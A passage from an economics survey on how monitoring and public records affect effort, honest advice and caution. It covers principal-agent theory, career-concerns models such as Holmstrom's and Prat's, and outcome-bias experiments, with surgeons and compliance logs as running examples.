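Kim's (1995) *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* uses the ratio f_a/f to rank more pairs of monitors than Blackwell's order does. The ratio always averages zero across reports, and Kim ranks one monitor above another if its ratios are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. With the better monitor, the employer can reward or punish reports that respond more strongly to effort, which gives the same incentive with less risk.

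Kim's order can rank logs that Blackwell's order can't, such as D and E. As effort rises from low to middling to high, the probability of an "active" reading goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 for D, and from 0.4 to 0.51 to 0.6 for E. Suppose these probabilities change smoothly with effort and the employer wants middling effort. The ratios at middling effort are 1 and −1 for D, and about 0.2 and −0.2 for E, so D is better in Kim's order.

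This comparison relies on the *first-order approach*, which assumes that a pay rule works if the worker can't gain from a small change in effort. *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems* shows that without this assumption an employer may do better with the monitor that Kim's order ranks lower. To illustrate this with D and E, suppose the worker is indifferent to risk and can choose only the three levels of effort, which cost 0, 0.52 and 1. With log E, a bonus of 5 for "active" leaves the worker with 2.00 after low effort, 2.03 after middling effort and 2.00 after high effort, so the worker chooses middling effort. With log D, no pay rule leads the worker to choose it. Each step up in effort raises the chance of "active" by the same amount, but the first step costs 0.52 and the second only 0.48, so any bonus that makes the first step worthwhile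 also makes the second worthwhile.

In 1982 Holmstrom still considered it an open question whether employers needed an order as strict as Blackwell's. Xia's *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* answers that question without the first-order approach. The worker's action has a finite number of possible results, the monitor reports on the result, and the employer seeks the cheapest pay rule that induces a chosen action. Xia puts almost no restrictions on which actions are available or how much the worker dislikes them, but assumes that the action doesn't change the worker's attitude to risk.

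The central idea is that a pay rule motivates a worker only through the average utility it provides in each state. For each monitor, Xia considers the set of averages that an employer could create. One monitor is better than another for a whole class of problems exactly when its set contains the other's. Different limits on pay give different sets and therefore different orders:

| Order | Payments allowed | What a higher-ranked monitor guarantees |
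|---|---|---|
| Column space | Any | The employer can induce at least as many actions |
| Conic span | Not negative | Costs are no higher if the worker is indifferent to risk and can't pay fines |
| Zonotope | Not negative, with an upper limit | Costs are no higher for any attitude to risk |

Each order in the table is stricter than the one above it. Xia compares a steady monitor that is right 70 percent of the time with a patchy one that gives no reading half the time and is otherwise right 80 percent of the time. In one problem with a risk-neutral worker who can't pay fines, the steady monitor costs the employer 3.5 and the patchy one 2.67. If the worker instead values pay at its square root, the steady monitor costs 17.5 and the patchy one 17.8. The patchy monitor requires a larger bonus that the worker receives less often, and the employer has to compensate a risk-averse worker for that.

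When there are only two states, the zonotope order is the same as Blackwell's, so the answer to the open question is yes for logs A and C, and each must be cheaper than the other in some pay problem.

With three or more states, Blackwell's order is too strict. Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, studies the zonotope order under another name and gives an example that we can apply to the three levels of effort. One log shows the level correctly nine times in ten and is otherwise blank. The other rules out one of the two levels the worker didn't choose, each with equal probability. The first log looks far better, but the second is not a garbling of it. Someone trying to reproduce the second log from the first would have to guess which level to rule out whenever the first was blank, and would sometimes rule out the level the worker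 chose, which the second log never does.

An employer can use the first log in place of the second without reproducing the second log's reports exactly. Suppose a pay rule for the second log pays £100 when it reports "not low". The worker's average pay is then zero after low effort and £50 after middling or high effort. With the first log, the employer can match these averages by paying £55.56 whenever it names middling or high effort, and the worker bears less risk. Chen proves that the first log is at least as good as the second for inducing any action at the lowest cost, provided that pay is bounded and utility is separable.

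These rankings assume that the employer rewrites the pay rule to suit the new monitor. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) finds that more precise measurement can weaken the incentive to work when pay rises with output only above a threshold. Suppose typical output is 100, the threshold is 110 and random errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The worker has a 16 percent chance of passing the threshold and being rewarded for extra output. If the standard deviation falls to 4, that chance falls to 0.6 percent. The employer would probably have to lower the threshold to benefit from the better measure.

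### Relationships without a written contract

Many employers can't write a contract that covers every entry in a log, and rely on the threat of ending the relationship. Suppose a worker earns a fixed wage in each period, values next period at 90 percent of this one, and loses the job after a "non-compliant" entry, with no other job to go to. The wage must be at least

c + c × (1 − 0.9 p_h) / [0.9 (p_h − p_l)]

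to make high effort worthwhile. That is 1.30c with log A, 1.88c with log B and 1.22c with log C. Log C is the cheapest here because it never costs a hard-working employee the job. A wage of 1.5c would sustain high effort with A but not with its noisy copy.

Kandori proved a general result of this kind in 1992 for repeated games in which everyone sees the same imperfect signal of what the players did. According to *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023), making the signal more informative in Blackwell's sense either enlarges the set of average payoffs that the players can sustain or leaves it unchanged, however patient the players are. One way to see why is that players with the better signal can publicly add noise to it and react only to the noisy version. If everyone else ignores the original signal, nobody gains by reacting to it. The larger set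 may include worse outcomes as well as better ones, so the result doesn't guarantee that the players will do better.

It also covers only signals about what people have already done. Kim and Obara cite a 2015 model by Kloosterman in which a clearer public forecast of the next period's conditions can shrink the set. This makes sense because someone who learns that the relationship is about to become less valuable has less to lose by cheating now.

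### Why an employer can ignore a log and the public can't

All the contracts above, except the fixed wage with the threat of dismissal, depend on the employer keeping to the pay rule. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) state the usual assumption that the employer will not change the contract later, even if both sides would gain from the change, as they often would. A hospital that offers the £114.80 and £12.76 contract with log A expects everyone to work hard, so it believes that any "non-compliant" entry is a false alarm, but it still pays only £12.76. If it forgave every false alarm, nobody would have a reason to work hard. Holmstrom suggests that firms keep even unwritten promises of this kind because they care about their reputation as employers.

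The public updates its beliefs without making any such promise. In the 2025 advice model, the public learned nothing new about effort from the log, but it could still be valuable to the hospital as a basis for pay.

An employer can also commit only to its own payments and can't control what other employers believe about a worker. Gan and Li (2026), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, model an employer who commits to bonuses for success while other employers judge the worker's ability from the outcome. Suppose effort raises the chance of success more for able workers. If other employers expect the worker to slack, they learn less about ability from a success, so a success raises the worker's future pay by less. A bonus just large enough to motivate effort when other employers expect hard work is then too small. The employer can respond by offering some workers larger bonuses.

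Whether a log harms a surgeon who dislikes risk can depend on whether the people who use it can commit to ignoring it. In the earlier example with two levels of effort, the surgeon's reputation after a failure was 0.426 without a log, and either 0.337 or 0.472 with one. A hospital could promise to pay the surgeon the same amount after any failure, whatever the log shows, so the log would add no risk to the surgeon's pay. But a referring doctor who has read the log can't choose to keep believing 0.426, so the surgeon's reputation would still depend on what the log shows.

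## Theory of reputation: models in which more information helps or harms

The public can't promise to ignore a record, so the effect of publishing one depends on what it contains. Economists have studied records of results, a person's own decisions, luck, and task difficulty, as well as whether failures stay on file. Their conclusions differ mostly because they study different records.

### Clearer results and harder work

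Holmstrom started this line of research with *Managerial Incentive Problems: A Dynamic Perspective* (1982; journal version 1999). In this model, a worker earns a fixed wage today, and future employers will pay whatever they think the worker's talent is worth. The worker therefore has a reason to make an effort even without a bonus.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, set out a two-period version. The worker's result is

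y = θ + a + ε,

where θ is talent, a is effort and ε is luck. Talent and luck follow normal distributions, and nobody knows θ, not even the worker. Employers can't see effort, but they expect some level a* and subtract it from the result. Their estimate of talent is then

E(θ | y) = θ̄ + w × (y − a* − θ̄), with w = var(θ) / [var(θ) + var(ε)],

where θ̄ is average talent. One more unit of effort raises the result by one unit and the estimate by w. If the worker values a pound tomorrow at δ pounds today, they will work until the marginal cost of effort equals δw.

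Suppose δ = 0.9, effort costs a²/2, and talent and luck both have a variance of 1. Then w is one half and the worker chooses an effort of 0.45. If a clearer measure of results halves the variance of luck, w rises to two-thirds and effort to 0.60. This is an improvement, because a unit of effort produces a unit of output and the ideal effort would be 1. Employers expect the effort and subtract it when they judge talent, so it doesn't fool them. But under the original measure, a worker who stopped trying would look 0.225 units less talented than they are.

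The noisier result is a garbling of the clearer one, so here a monitor that ranks higher in Blackwell's order always produces at least as much effort. Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* corrects some mathematical errors in the 1999 version and finds that Holmstrom's results stay qualitatively the same.

Clearer results also put reputation at greater risk. Dewatripont and colleagues show that when talent is normally distributed, the marginal incentive to work equals the variance of the worker's future reputation divided by the variance of talent. In the example, halving the variance of luck raises the variance of reputation from 0.50 to 0.67. The incentive therefore rises by a third, and so does the Jensen loss, which equals the variance of reputation for someone with the unit curvature used earlier. A surgeon who has to operate will work harder, but a surgeon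 who has a choice also has more reason to advise conservative care.

### Talent, luck and effort

Outsiders may also learn about the parts of a result separately. To cover such cases, Dewatripont and colleagues derive a general condition for the equilibrium level of effort:

c′(a*) = cov(θ, f_a / f).

Here c′ is the marginal cost of effort, measured in units of future reward. As in the theory of pay, the ratio f_a/f measures how strongly a report points to extra effort. The condition comes from differentiating the worker's expected reward, the sum over reports of E(θ | report) × f(report | a), with respect to a while holding the market's expectations fixed. The derivative is the average of θ × f_a/f, which equals the covariance because f_a/f averages zero.

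Effort therefore improves a reputation only if the reports it makes more likely are also those that talented people tend to produce. The same condition holds under a contract, with the utility of pay in place of θ, but the employer then chooses the reward for each report, whereas Bayes' rule fixes the reputational reward.

Three additions to the example show how much depends on the kind of fact:

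| What employers learn in addition to the result | w | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| A test of talent that halves the uncertainty about it | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| A record of luck that halves its variance | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| A noisy log of the worker's own effort | 1/2 | 0.45 |

The test lowers effort because the worker has less left to prove. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2023) studies a similar problem for a regulator overseeing a monitor, such as an auditor. The monitor is most motivated by its reputation when that reputation is neither very high nor very low. The regulator therefore does better by releasing information with noise or random delays than by being transparent, and verifiable disclosure eliminates the monitor's incentive.

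The noisy log of the worker's own effort changes nothing because, as in the 2025 advice model, outsiders have already worked out how much effort to expect. (A perfectly accurate log would be different. Employers would subtract the effort they saw, and the worker would gain nothing by trying.)

For a surgeon, how much a patient exercises is luck, so a log of that exercise belongs in the third row. The log makes results a better measure of the surgeon, who then works harder. The model doesn't cover which treatment the surgeon recommends.

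Dewatripont and colleagues also describe a case in which an outside observation discourages effort. A worker's effort wears out a machine, and employers see only the machine's condition. Talented workers keep their machines in better shape, so a worker who wants to look talented uses the machine less.

Even a more detailed record of the result itself can reduce effort. In another of their examples, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability. Working hard adds one point to the grade, but the student dislikes it as much as losing half a point of reputation. If the university publishes exact grades, hard work helps only a student with a talent of 0, who can be mistaken for one with a talent of 1. Students don't know their own talent, so the expected gain from working hard is one-third of a point, which is too small to persuade them to do it.

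Now suppose the university publishes only whether the grade was at least 1. If employers expect students to work, everyone passes and a pass is worth 2, the average talent. A student who didn't work would have a one-in-three chance of failing and being taken for a 0, so working gains two-thirds of a point on average and is worth the effort. Pass or fail is a garbling of the grade, yet it produces more effort, because grouping mediocre students with brilliant ones makes a pass worth more.

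The large gap between talents of 1 and 5 is essential here. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that exact grades give at least as much incentive whenever talent and luck are independent and have log-concave distributions, a class that includes the normal. The general conditions are that a higher result is better news about both talent and effort.

### Seeing the decision and seeing what came of it

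An expert who doesn't slack may still ignore their own evidence. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about an expert's decision from information about its consequences. The expert in the model doesn't know their own ability and cares only about their reputation, with a payoff that rises linearly with it.

We can set up the model with surgeons. An operation is either right or wrong for a patient, and the surgeon privately reaches a favourable or unfavourable assessment. Able surgeons reach a favourable one with probability g₁ when the operation is right and g₀ when it is wrong. For less able surgeons the probabilities are b₁ and b₀. Prat assumes that

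g₀ < b₀ < b₁ < g₁,

so both kinds of surgeon have useful evidence and able surgeons have better evidence in both kinds of case. The public eventually learns whether the advice was right, even when the surgeon advised against operating.

Prat's main example is a limiting case of these inequalities. Half the patients need the operation and half the surgeons are able. Able surgeons always recognise a patient who needs the operation (g₁ = 1) but do no better than chance with the others (g₀ = 0.5). Less able surgeons do no better than chance with any patient.

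In the first case, the public learns only whether the advice was right. Able surgeons who follow their assessments are right 75 percent of the time and less able ones 50 percent, so reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after right advice and falls to 0.33 after wrong advice. (Prat gives 0.40 for reputation after wrong advice, but then the average reputation would not be 0.50.) The surgeon does best by trying to be right, and 62.5 percent of patients get the right advice.

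If the public also sees what the surgeon advised, and expects surgeons to follow their assessments, reputations are:

| Advice | The operation was right | The operation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Don't operate | 0 | 0.50 |

A surgeon who advised operating looks at least as good as one who didn't, whatever the truth turns out to be, so surgeons with unfavourable assessments recommend the operation too. The advice therefore carries no information about the patient, only half the patients get the right treatment, and the public learns nothing about the surgeons.

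Prat gives an exact condition for when publishing the decision is safe. If a favourable assessment is the better news about ability, and both kinds of surgeon and both kinds of patient are equally common, honest advice survives when

(g₀ + b₀) / (g₁ + b₁) ≤ (b₀ − g₀) / (g₁ − b₁).

The right-hand side compares how much a surgeon's ability helps with patients who shouldn't have the operation and with those who should. In the example it is zero and the left-hand side is two-thirds, so surgeons would not stay honest. They would stay honest if able surgeons reached a favourable assessment in no more than a quarter of the cases where the operation was wrong. Publishing the decision would then be an improvement, because surgeons would give the same advice and the public would learn more about them.

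Conformity can take the form of caution instead. If able surgeons stood out by recognising patients who should *not* have the operation, the same argument with the labels reversed would lead every surgeon to advise against it, even without a concave payoff.

Earlier research found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Prat suggests that conformity may be the reason, since pension fund managers explain their strategies to clients, while mutual fund investors look mainly at returns. Later researchers have tested the idea with transcripts of central-bank meetings.

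### Whose action is in the log?

A hospital's compliance log may contain both kinds of entry that Prat distinguishes. An entry showing that the surgeon chose the treatment in the guidelines records the expert's own decision and could encourage conformity, but one showing that the patient missed six therapy sessions records someone else's effort and helps the public judge whether the surgeon was right to recommend an operation that failed. In the 2025 advice model, the public already sees the recommendation, so the danger of conformity exists with or without a log, and the log adds information only about consequences.

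Prat finds that information about consequences complements information about decisions, so the public can more safely see the decision when it learns the consequences more often. Suppose able surgeons reach a favourable assessment in 20 percent of the cases where the operation is wrong, with the other figures as before, and the public always sees the advice. A surgeon with an unfavourable assessment who gives honest advice expects a reputation of 0.444. Recommending the operation instead brings 0.392 on average if the public later learns the truth, and 0.545 if it doesn't. The surgeon therefore gives honest advice only if the public learns the truth about at least 66 percent of operations. A log of the patient's exercise could raise the share above that level.

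In this case the log would *reduce* the number of operations, since surgeons had been tempted to recommend too many. If they were instead tempted to recommend too few, the public would need to learn more about patients who didn't have the operation, and a log of how well surgeons operate would contain no information about those patients.

### Three older explanations of caution

In the model by Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), managers are cautious because they are risk-averse and investing, unlike doing nothing, tests their talent. The paper treats reputation as a cause of incentive problems, whereas earlier work had often treated it as a cure. A more informative result makes the test riskier and should make managers more cautious, unless their contracts limit their losses.

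In Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, outsiders notice whether a project failed but can't tell how ambitious it was, so managers build a reputation by avoiding failure. Suppose outsiders expect everyone to choose a modest project, which succeeds 95 percent of the time for able managers and 85 percent for less able ones. If they initially put the probability that a manager is able at 0.5, it rises to 0.528 after a success and falls to 0.25 after a failure. A bold project that succeeds only 60 percent of the time but earns three times as much would be better for the shareholders, but it would lower the manager's expected reputation to 0.417, while the modest project would keep it at 0.500.

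If outsiders could see which project the manager chose, they would compare the result with the usual success rate for such projects. A manager who didn't know their own talent would then expect a reputation of 0.5 from either project and, if their payoff were linear in reputation, would have no reason to avoid the bold one. Seeing the decision therefore reduces caution here. In Prat's model it can produce conformity, because the decision also reveals the expert's private assessment, which is itself evidence about ability.

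This kind of caution benefits lenders, who lose money when a project fails but don't share in a large success. Hirshleifer and Thakor argue that managers' concern for their reputations therefore makes it easier for firms to borrow.

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, considers managers who know their own ability and lose their jobs if they seem too weak. When a manager follows standard practice, employers can judge the manager's ability quite accurately by comparing the results with those of others doing the same. They have no such benchmark for an innovation. Suppose, to simplify, that an employer measures ability with a normally distributed error and dismisses anyone who scores below zero. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 with standard practice and 1 with an innovation.

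| Manager's true ability | Chance of dismissal with standard practice | Chance of dismissal with an innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost zero | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 16% |
| −1 | 98% | 84% |

The manager in the middle row stays with standard practice, even if the innovation is better for the firm. The best manager can safely innovate, and the worst has little to lose by trying. This matches Zwiebel's result that innovators come from the two ends of the scale. Judging innovations more accurately would make the solid manager bolder and remove the weak manager's reason to gamble. A log of how well surgeons carried out an unfamiliar operation might have the same effect on them, by standing in for the missing benchmark.

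### Whether anyone could have known

Sometimes the best advice is to admit that nobody can tell what will happen. Backus and Little (2020) argue in *I Don't Know* that experts who want to seem competent are reluctant to admit this, and that checking whether their predictions come true may not be enough to get them to do so. Checking whether any expert could have known the answer can help.

Suppose, for example, that 40 percent of questions are answerable and half of all experts are able. Able experts know the answers to the answerable questions and recognise the rest as unanswerable, while less able experts can do neither. If everyone were honest, able experts would say "I don't know" 60 percent of the time and less able experts always would, so saying it would lower an expert's reputation, the probability that they are able, from 0.5 to 0.375. An expert who guessed between two possible outcomes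 would be right half the time and would then pass for an able expert who knew the answer. Even if a wrong guess reduced their reputation to zero, guessing would give them an average reputation of 0.5, above the 0.375 from admitting ignorance, so experts would not stay honest.

If evaluators also learn whether the question was answerable, an able expert who says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question keeps a reputation of 0.5. A guess, even a lucky one, reveals that the expert couldn't tell the question was unanswerable. Less able experts don't know which kind of question they face. Their expected reputation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if they admit ignorance and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 if they guess, so they admit ignorance too.

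In a hospital, the equivalent would be a later review of whether any surgeon could have settled the question from the scans. An effort log shows whether people carried out the advice well, but not whether good advice was possible.

### Advice that prevents its own test

In Camara and Nicolas Dupuis's model, described earlier, experts can also avoid judgement by advising people to do nothing. Camara and Dupuis prove that when feedback about projects becomes more accurate, experts give honest advice in at least as wide a range of cases as before, however optimistic the audience is.

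Suppose experts' assessments are right 75 percent of the time on average. Working through Camara and Dupuis's condition for honesty gives the following limits:

| Accuracy of feedback on projects the expert advised against | Smallest share of good projects at which experts honestly report a favourable assessment |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50% |
| 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 25% |

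Feedback of this kind might come from patients who had the operation elsewhere, or from a registry that compares similar patients. A second expert can also help, because people may try the project on that expert's advice, which reveals whether the first was right. But Camara and Dupuis find that competition makes honest advice harder when a single expert couldn't have suppressed the feedback.

The accuracy of feedback on projects that people try doesn't affect the figures in the table. Feedback deters a lie only if it follows that lie, and nobody tries the project after a cautious lie. An effort log therefore can't reduce this kind of caution, because there is no effort to record.

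The log can also deter the opposite lie, which is to recommend a doubtful project because most projects are good. Suppose the log raises the accuracy of feedback on attempted projects from 70 to 90 percent, while the audience still learns nothing about rejected ones. Experts then report unfavourable assessments honestly as long as no more than 65 percent of projects are good, compared with 54 percent before. Clients who would have gone ahead with every project now hear credible warnings about some of them, so they make better decisions and take fewer risks.

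### Failures that stay on the record

*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) also reaches the opposite conclusion, that a fuller record makes experts bolder. Its main application is Registered Reports, studies that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. A laboratory can then publish a null result that it might otherwise have left unpublished.

In the model, a success or failure stays on the record with some probability, which may differ between the two. If it stays, the expert receives V at the new reputation. If it doesn't, the expert receives nothing. The value of taking the risk is therefore

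P(success) × P(a success stays) × V(reputation after success) + P(failure) × P(a failure stays) × V(reputation after failure).

The surgeon in the first example succeeds in 72 percent of operations if able and 48 percent if not. Suppose that V is linear and that successes and safe advice always stay on the record. If half of all failures disappear, recommending an operation is worth 0.43 to a surgeon with a reputation of 0.5, compared with 0.50 for safe advice. For a surgeon with a reputation of 0.9, the figures are 0.77 and 0.90. The more trusted surgeon loses more by recommending the operation, so caution rises with reputation. If every failure stays on the record, the operation and safe advice are worth the same to both surgeons, and the caution disappears.

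Lukyanov predicts that after a journal adopts Registered Reports, well-known researchers will increase their share of risky projects more than others will, and that fewer of the risky projects will succeed, because researchers will be less selective.

This result depends on the assumption that a failure that disappears is worth nothing to the expert. That is reasonable if an unpublished study earns no credit, or if "disappearing" means that the expert loses the job. It is much less reasonable for a surgeon whose failure never comes to light. If the surgeon's reputation then stayed at 0.5, operating would be worth 0.53 when half of failures disappear and 0.50 when none do, so more visible failures would make the surgeon more cautious. If the public knew about the operation and took silence to mean failure, visibility would make no difference.

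In their companion paper, Lukyanov and Vlasova instead assume that the expert's reputation does not change when the client rejects a risky project. The chance of rejection then does not affect the cutoff, because it reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

The visibility paper also claims that a straight-line V gives no reason for caution if all outcomes are equally likely to stay on the record and safe advice reveals nothing about ability, which is correct at the public's odds. Lukyanov adds that if V is concave, caution increases with reputation. But the proof shows only that the gamble lowers expected V when V is concave, not that this loss grows as reputation rises. With unit curvature, the surgeon's Jensen loss is 0.015 at a reputation of 0.5 and only 0.002 at 0.9, so the better-regarded surgeon has less reason for caution.

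An effort log doesn't change how many failures stay on the record, so the visibility result doesn't apply to it directly. The result could apply if the log led a hospital to keep surgeons it would otherwise have dismissed after a failure.

The table sets out the models by what outsiders learn.

| Model | What outsiders learn more about | Shape of the payoff | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom (1982) | The result | Straight line | More effort |
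| Dewatripont and colleagues | Talent | Straight line | Less effort |
| Dewatripont and colleagues | Luck, including other people's effort | Straight line | More effort |
| Dewatripont and colleagues | The exact grade instead of pass or fail | Straight line | Less effort in the example, but not with normal distributions |
| Prat | The consequences of a decision | Straight line | More honest advice |
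| Prat | The expert's own decision | Straight line | Sometimes conformity, which may be bold or cautious |
| Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa | The result of an investment | Concave, unless the contract limits losses | More caution if concave |
| Hirshleifer and Thakor | How ambitious the project was | Straight line in the example | Less caution |
| Zwiebel | How well an innovator performed | A sudden drop at dismissal | Solid managers bolder, weak ones less inclined to gamble |
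| Backus and Little | Whether the question was answerable | Straight line in the example | More admissions of ignorance |
| Camara and Dupuis | Projects the expert advised against | Straight line | Less caution |
| Camara and Dupuis | Projects the expert recommended | Straight line | More honest warnings |
| Lukyanov | Failures that would have disappeared | Straight line | Less caution if a vanished failure is worth nothing, more if it leaves reputation unchanged |

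## Controlled experiments: do evaluators excuse bad luck when they can see effort?

The models above assume that the public interprets records using Bayes' rule. For instance, people should blame a surgeon less for a failed operation when a log shows that the patient skipped the exercises. Psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that people judge this way. In 1988 Baron and Hershey gave the name *outcome bias* to the habit of judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when the judge knows that only chance made the difference. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) reports that Baron and Hershey also found that a patient's outcome affected how competent people expected the doctor to be in future.

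Baron and Hershey's subjects responded to hypothetical cases, but Brownback and Kuhn had students at two American universities play for money over 13 rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. One player, in effect a worker, started each round with $13, and the other, an employer, started with $7. The employer won another $6 if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. The employer started with one winning number, and the worker could buy the employer up to four more at 50 cents each. In the main version, the employer saw how many numbers the worker had bought and how the die had landed, and could then deduct up to $4 from the worker's money, paying 25 cents for each dollar deducted.

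The employer knew the worker's effort exactly, so the die roll added no information about it. Yet for the same effort, employers took 67 cents less from the worker after a win than after a loss, whereas an employer who wanted to punish only laziness would have ignored the die. Buying one more number saved the worker only 36 cents, so winning saved almost as much as buying two more numbers.

Employers who had just lost $6 may have punished workers out of disappointment. Brownback and Kuhn therefore paid 99 people online, who had nothing to gain or lose from the die roll, to decide on punishments. They showed another 100 people a series of single rounds, asked them to guess how many numbers each worker bought on average over all 13 rounds, and paid $1 for a close guess.

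| Who judged | What they decided | Effect of good luck | Effect of one more number bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Punishment | −$0.67 | −$0.36 |
| Outsiders | Punishment | −$0.28 | −$0.20 |
| Outsiders | Guess at the worker's average | +0.16 | +0.46 |

The last row is the closest to reputation in the theory. Good luck changed outsiders' guesses only about a third as much as one extra number did, but when outsiders decided on punishments, it had as much effect as 1.4 extra numbers. So people who can see effort seem to form fairly sensible beliefs, but punish bad luck more than those beliefs would justify. A log may work roughly as the theory predicts if all that matters is what referring doctors believe about a surgeon. It will work less well if the surgeon mainly fears complaints and sanctions.

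Some earlier experiments found that people don't blame someone for bad luck if that person has visibly made a sacrifice. Workers in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment made a sacrifice whenever they bought a number. Outcome bias was smaller for workers who had bought three or four numbers, but it didn't disappear.

### What the bias does to an excuse

In the earlier example, the patient's effort was either high or low, and the surgeon's reputation was 0.5 before the operation failed. A biased evaluator could make one of two mistakes here. The first is to give the log only half the weight it deserves, which leaves the evaluator halfway between the belief without a log and the correct belief with one. The second is to count the failure twice, once by itself and again together with the log. Brownback and Kuhn suggest that a mistake of the second kind may explain their results, since people often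 treat overlapping pieces of evidence as independent.

| Evaluator | Reputation after a failure with low effort | Reputation after a failure with high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Has no log | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Reads the log correctly | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Gives the log half weight | 0.449 | 0.382 |
| Counts the failure twice | 0.399 | 0.274 |

If evaluators give the log half weight, it has less effect on the surgeon's advice, whether it was making the surgeon bolder or more cautious. If they count the failure twice, the log no longer excuses the surgeon, and a surgeon whose patient did few of the exercises has a worse reputation than they would have had without a log. If evaluators also count successes twice, the variance of the surgeon's reputation is about three times what it would be under a correct reading of the log, which gives a surgeon with a concave V much more reason for caution. Few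 people are likely to make errors this large, given how little luck affected the outsiders' guesses.

The experiment didn't test one further step in these calculations. Brownback and Kuhn's evaluators saw the effort of the person they were judging, but people who read a log of the patient's exercise see the patient's effort and judge the surgeon.

### Blame for a choice made on someone else's behalf

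Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, studied a situation closer to giving advice. In their main experiment, 304 students played ten rounds with changing partners. One student, in effect an adviser, chose between a lottery and a certain sum of money for another, the client. The experimenters then rolled a die in front of everyone to settle the lottery, so the client learned what it would have paid even if the adviser had chosen the certain sum. Finally, the client could share up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the adviser and another adviser picked at random. On average, clients gave their own adviser:

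| Adviser's choice | Lottery won | Lottery lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $12.24 | $4.22 |
| Certain sum | $8.32 | $10.17 |

An adviser who chose the certain sum received $1.85 less when the lottery would have won, although the client's own payoff was the same either way. A bad mood alone doesn't explain this, because clients gave the other adviser more in these cases. Clients also rewarded good judgement, paying about 50 cents more for each dollar by which the chosen option was better on average. But luck had a much larger effect. An adviser who chose the lottery received $4.42 more if it won than if it lost, even after allowing for the quality of the choice and the client's own winnings.

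In two further versions, clients had to pay the advisers at least partly out of their own pockets. The penalty for a safe choice when the lottery would have won was $0.79 and $1.07 in these versions, compared with $1.67 in the main experiment after the same adjustments.

These payments would make a self-interested adviser cautious. Based on the averages in the table, choosing the lottery pays the adviser more than choosing the certain sum only if the chance of winning is above 60 percent. At even odds, the adviser earns $8.23 on average from choosing the lottery and $9.24 from choosing the certain sum. This calculation is rough because the ten lotteries had different prizes and odds, but it suggests that outcome bias can make even an adviser who doesn't mind risk cautious.

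Gurdal and colleagues think clients were following a rule that makes sense in more familiar situations. Advisers can usually look into the options before choosing, and clients can't see how much care they took, so paying for results is sensible, as in the theory of pay. A log of the adviser's work would remove this justification, but Brownback and Kuhn's results suggest people would still pay for luck.

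Loewenfeld has modelled how this could push advisers towards plainly worse options, and designed an experiment in which advisers choose between two lotteries for someone else. Suppose one lottery pays the number shown on a die, in dollars. The other pays $7 if the die shows 1, and otherwise a dollar less than the number shown. The second lottery is better because its six equally likely prizes are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $7, while the first lottery's are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. But the first lottery pays more on five rolls out of six, so a client who compares each result with what the other lottery would have paid will usually blame an adviser who made the better choice.

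### Judging better with less information

Blackwell's theorem assumes that people can ignore information that doesn't help them, but people with outcome bias may not be able to. In another version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, employers saw the worker's effort but didn't see the die until they had decided on a punishment. Buying one more number then reduced the worker's punishment by 57 cents instead of 36, so punishments followed effort more closely. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08, or 0.13 under a stricter test).

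A hospital could apply this idea by having the therapists' work reviewed by someone who doesn't know how the patient fared. This wouldn't work for judging whether the surgeon was right to operate, because the outcome is part of the evidence for that decision.

People also rarely choose to protect themselves from outcome bias. When Brownback and Kuhn let employers decide whether to see the die before punishing, about 90 percent looked when it was free, and 30 percent looked even when it cost 25 cents. Workers understood the bias better. When they controlled whether the employer saw the die, they revealed 85 percent of wins and 46 percent of losses, and 64 percent were willing to pay to reveal a win. A team that controls its own log might be just as selective about what it publishes.

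Rubin and Sheremeta (2015), in *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, come closest to testing the value of a more informative record. In each round of their experiment, which had 216 participants, an employer offered a wage and asked for a certain effort. The worker took the wage and chose any effort from 0 to 14. The employer could then give the worker up to $5 more or take up to $5 away, at a cost of 10 cents per dollar. The experiment had three versions:

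| Version | What the employer saw | Average effort | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | Effort, which was also the result | 6.40 | $4.11 |
| Luck, with a record of effort | Effort and luck separately | 4.69 | $3.35 |
| Luck, with no record of effort | Only the result, which was effort plus luck | 4.69 | $3.39 |

The record in the second version is more informative than the one in the third, since anyone who sees effort and luck separately can add them up. Yet it made no difference to average effort. Employers who had this record still responded to luck. When workers did less than asked, these employers took away $1.11 on average after bad luck and $0.32 after good luck. Workers who expect such treatment have less reason to make an effort. Each version had only nine independent groups of players, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the record.

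Rubin and Sheremeta compared a perfect record with none, so their results can't show what happens as a log gradually becomes more accurate. As in the other two experiments, players changed partners every round, so nobody had a lasting reputation to protect, and only a few dollars were at stake. A direct test of the 2025 advice model would pay advisers according to what evaluators later believed about their ability. It would also vary the accuracy of a log of someone else's effort and measure how strong the advisers' evidence had to be before they recommended a risky project.

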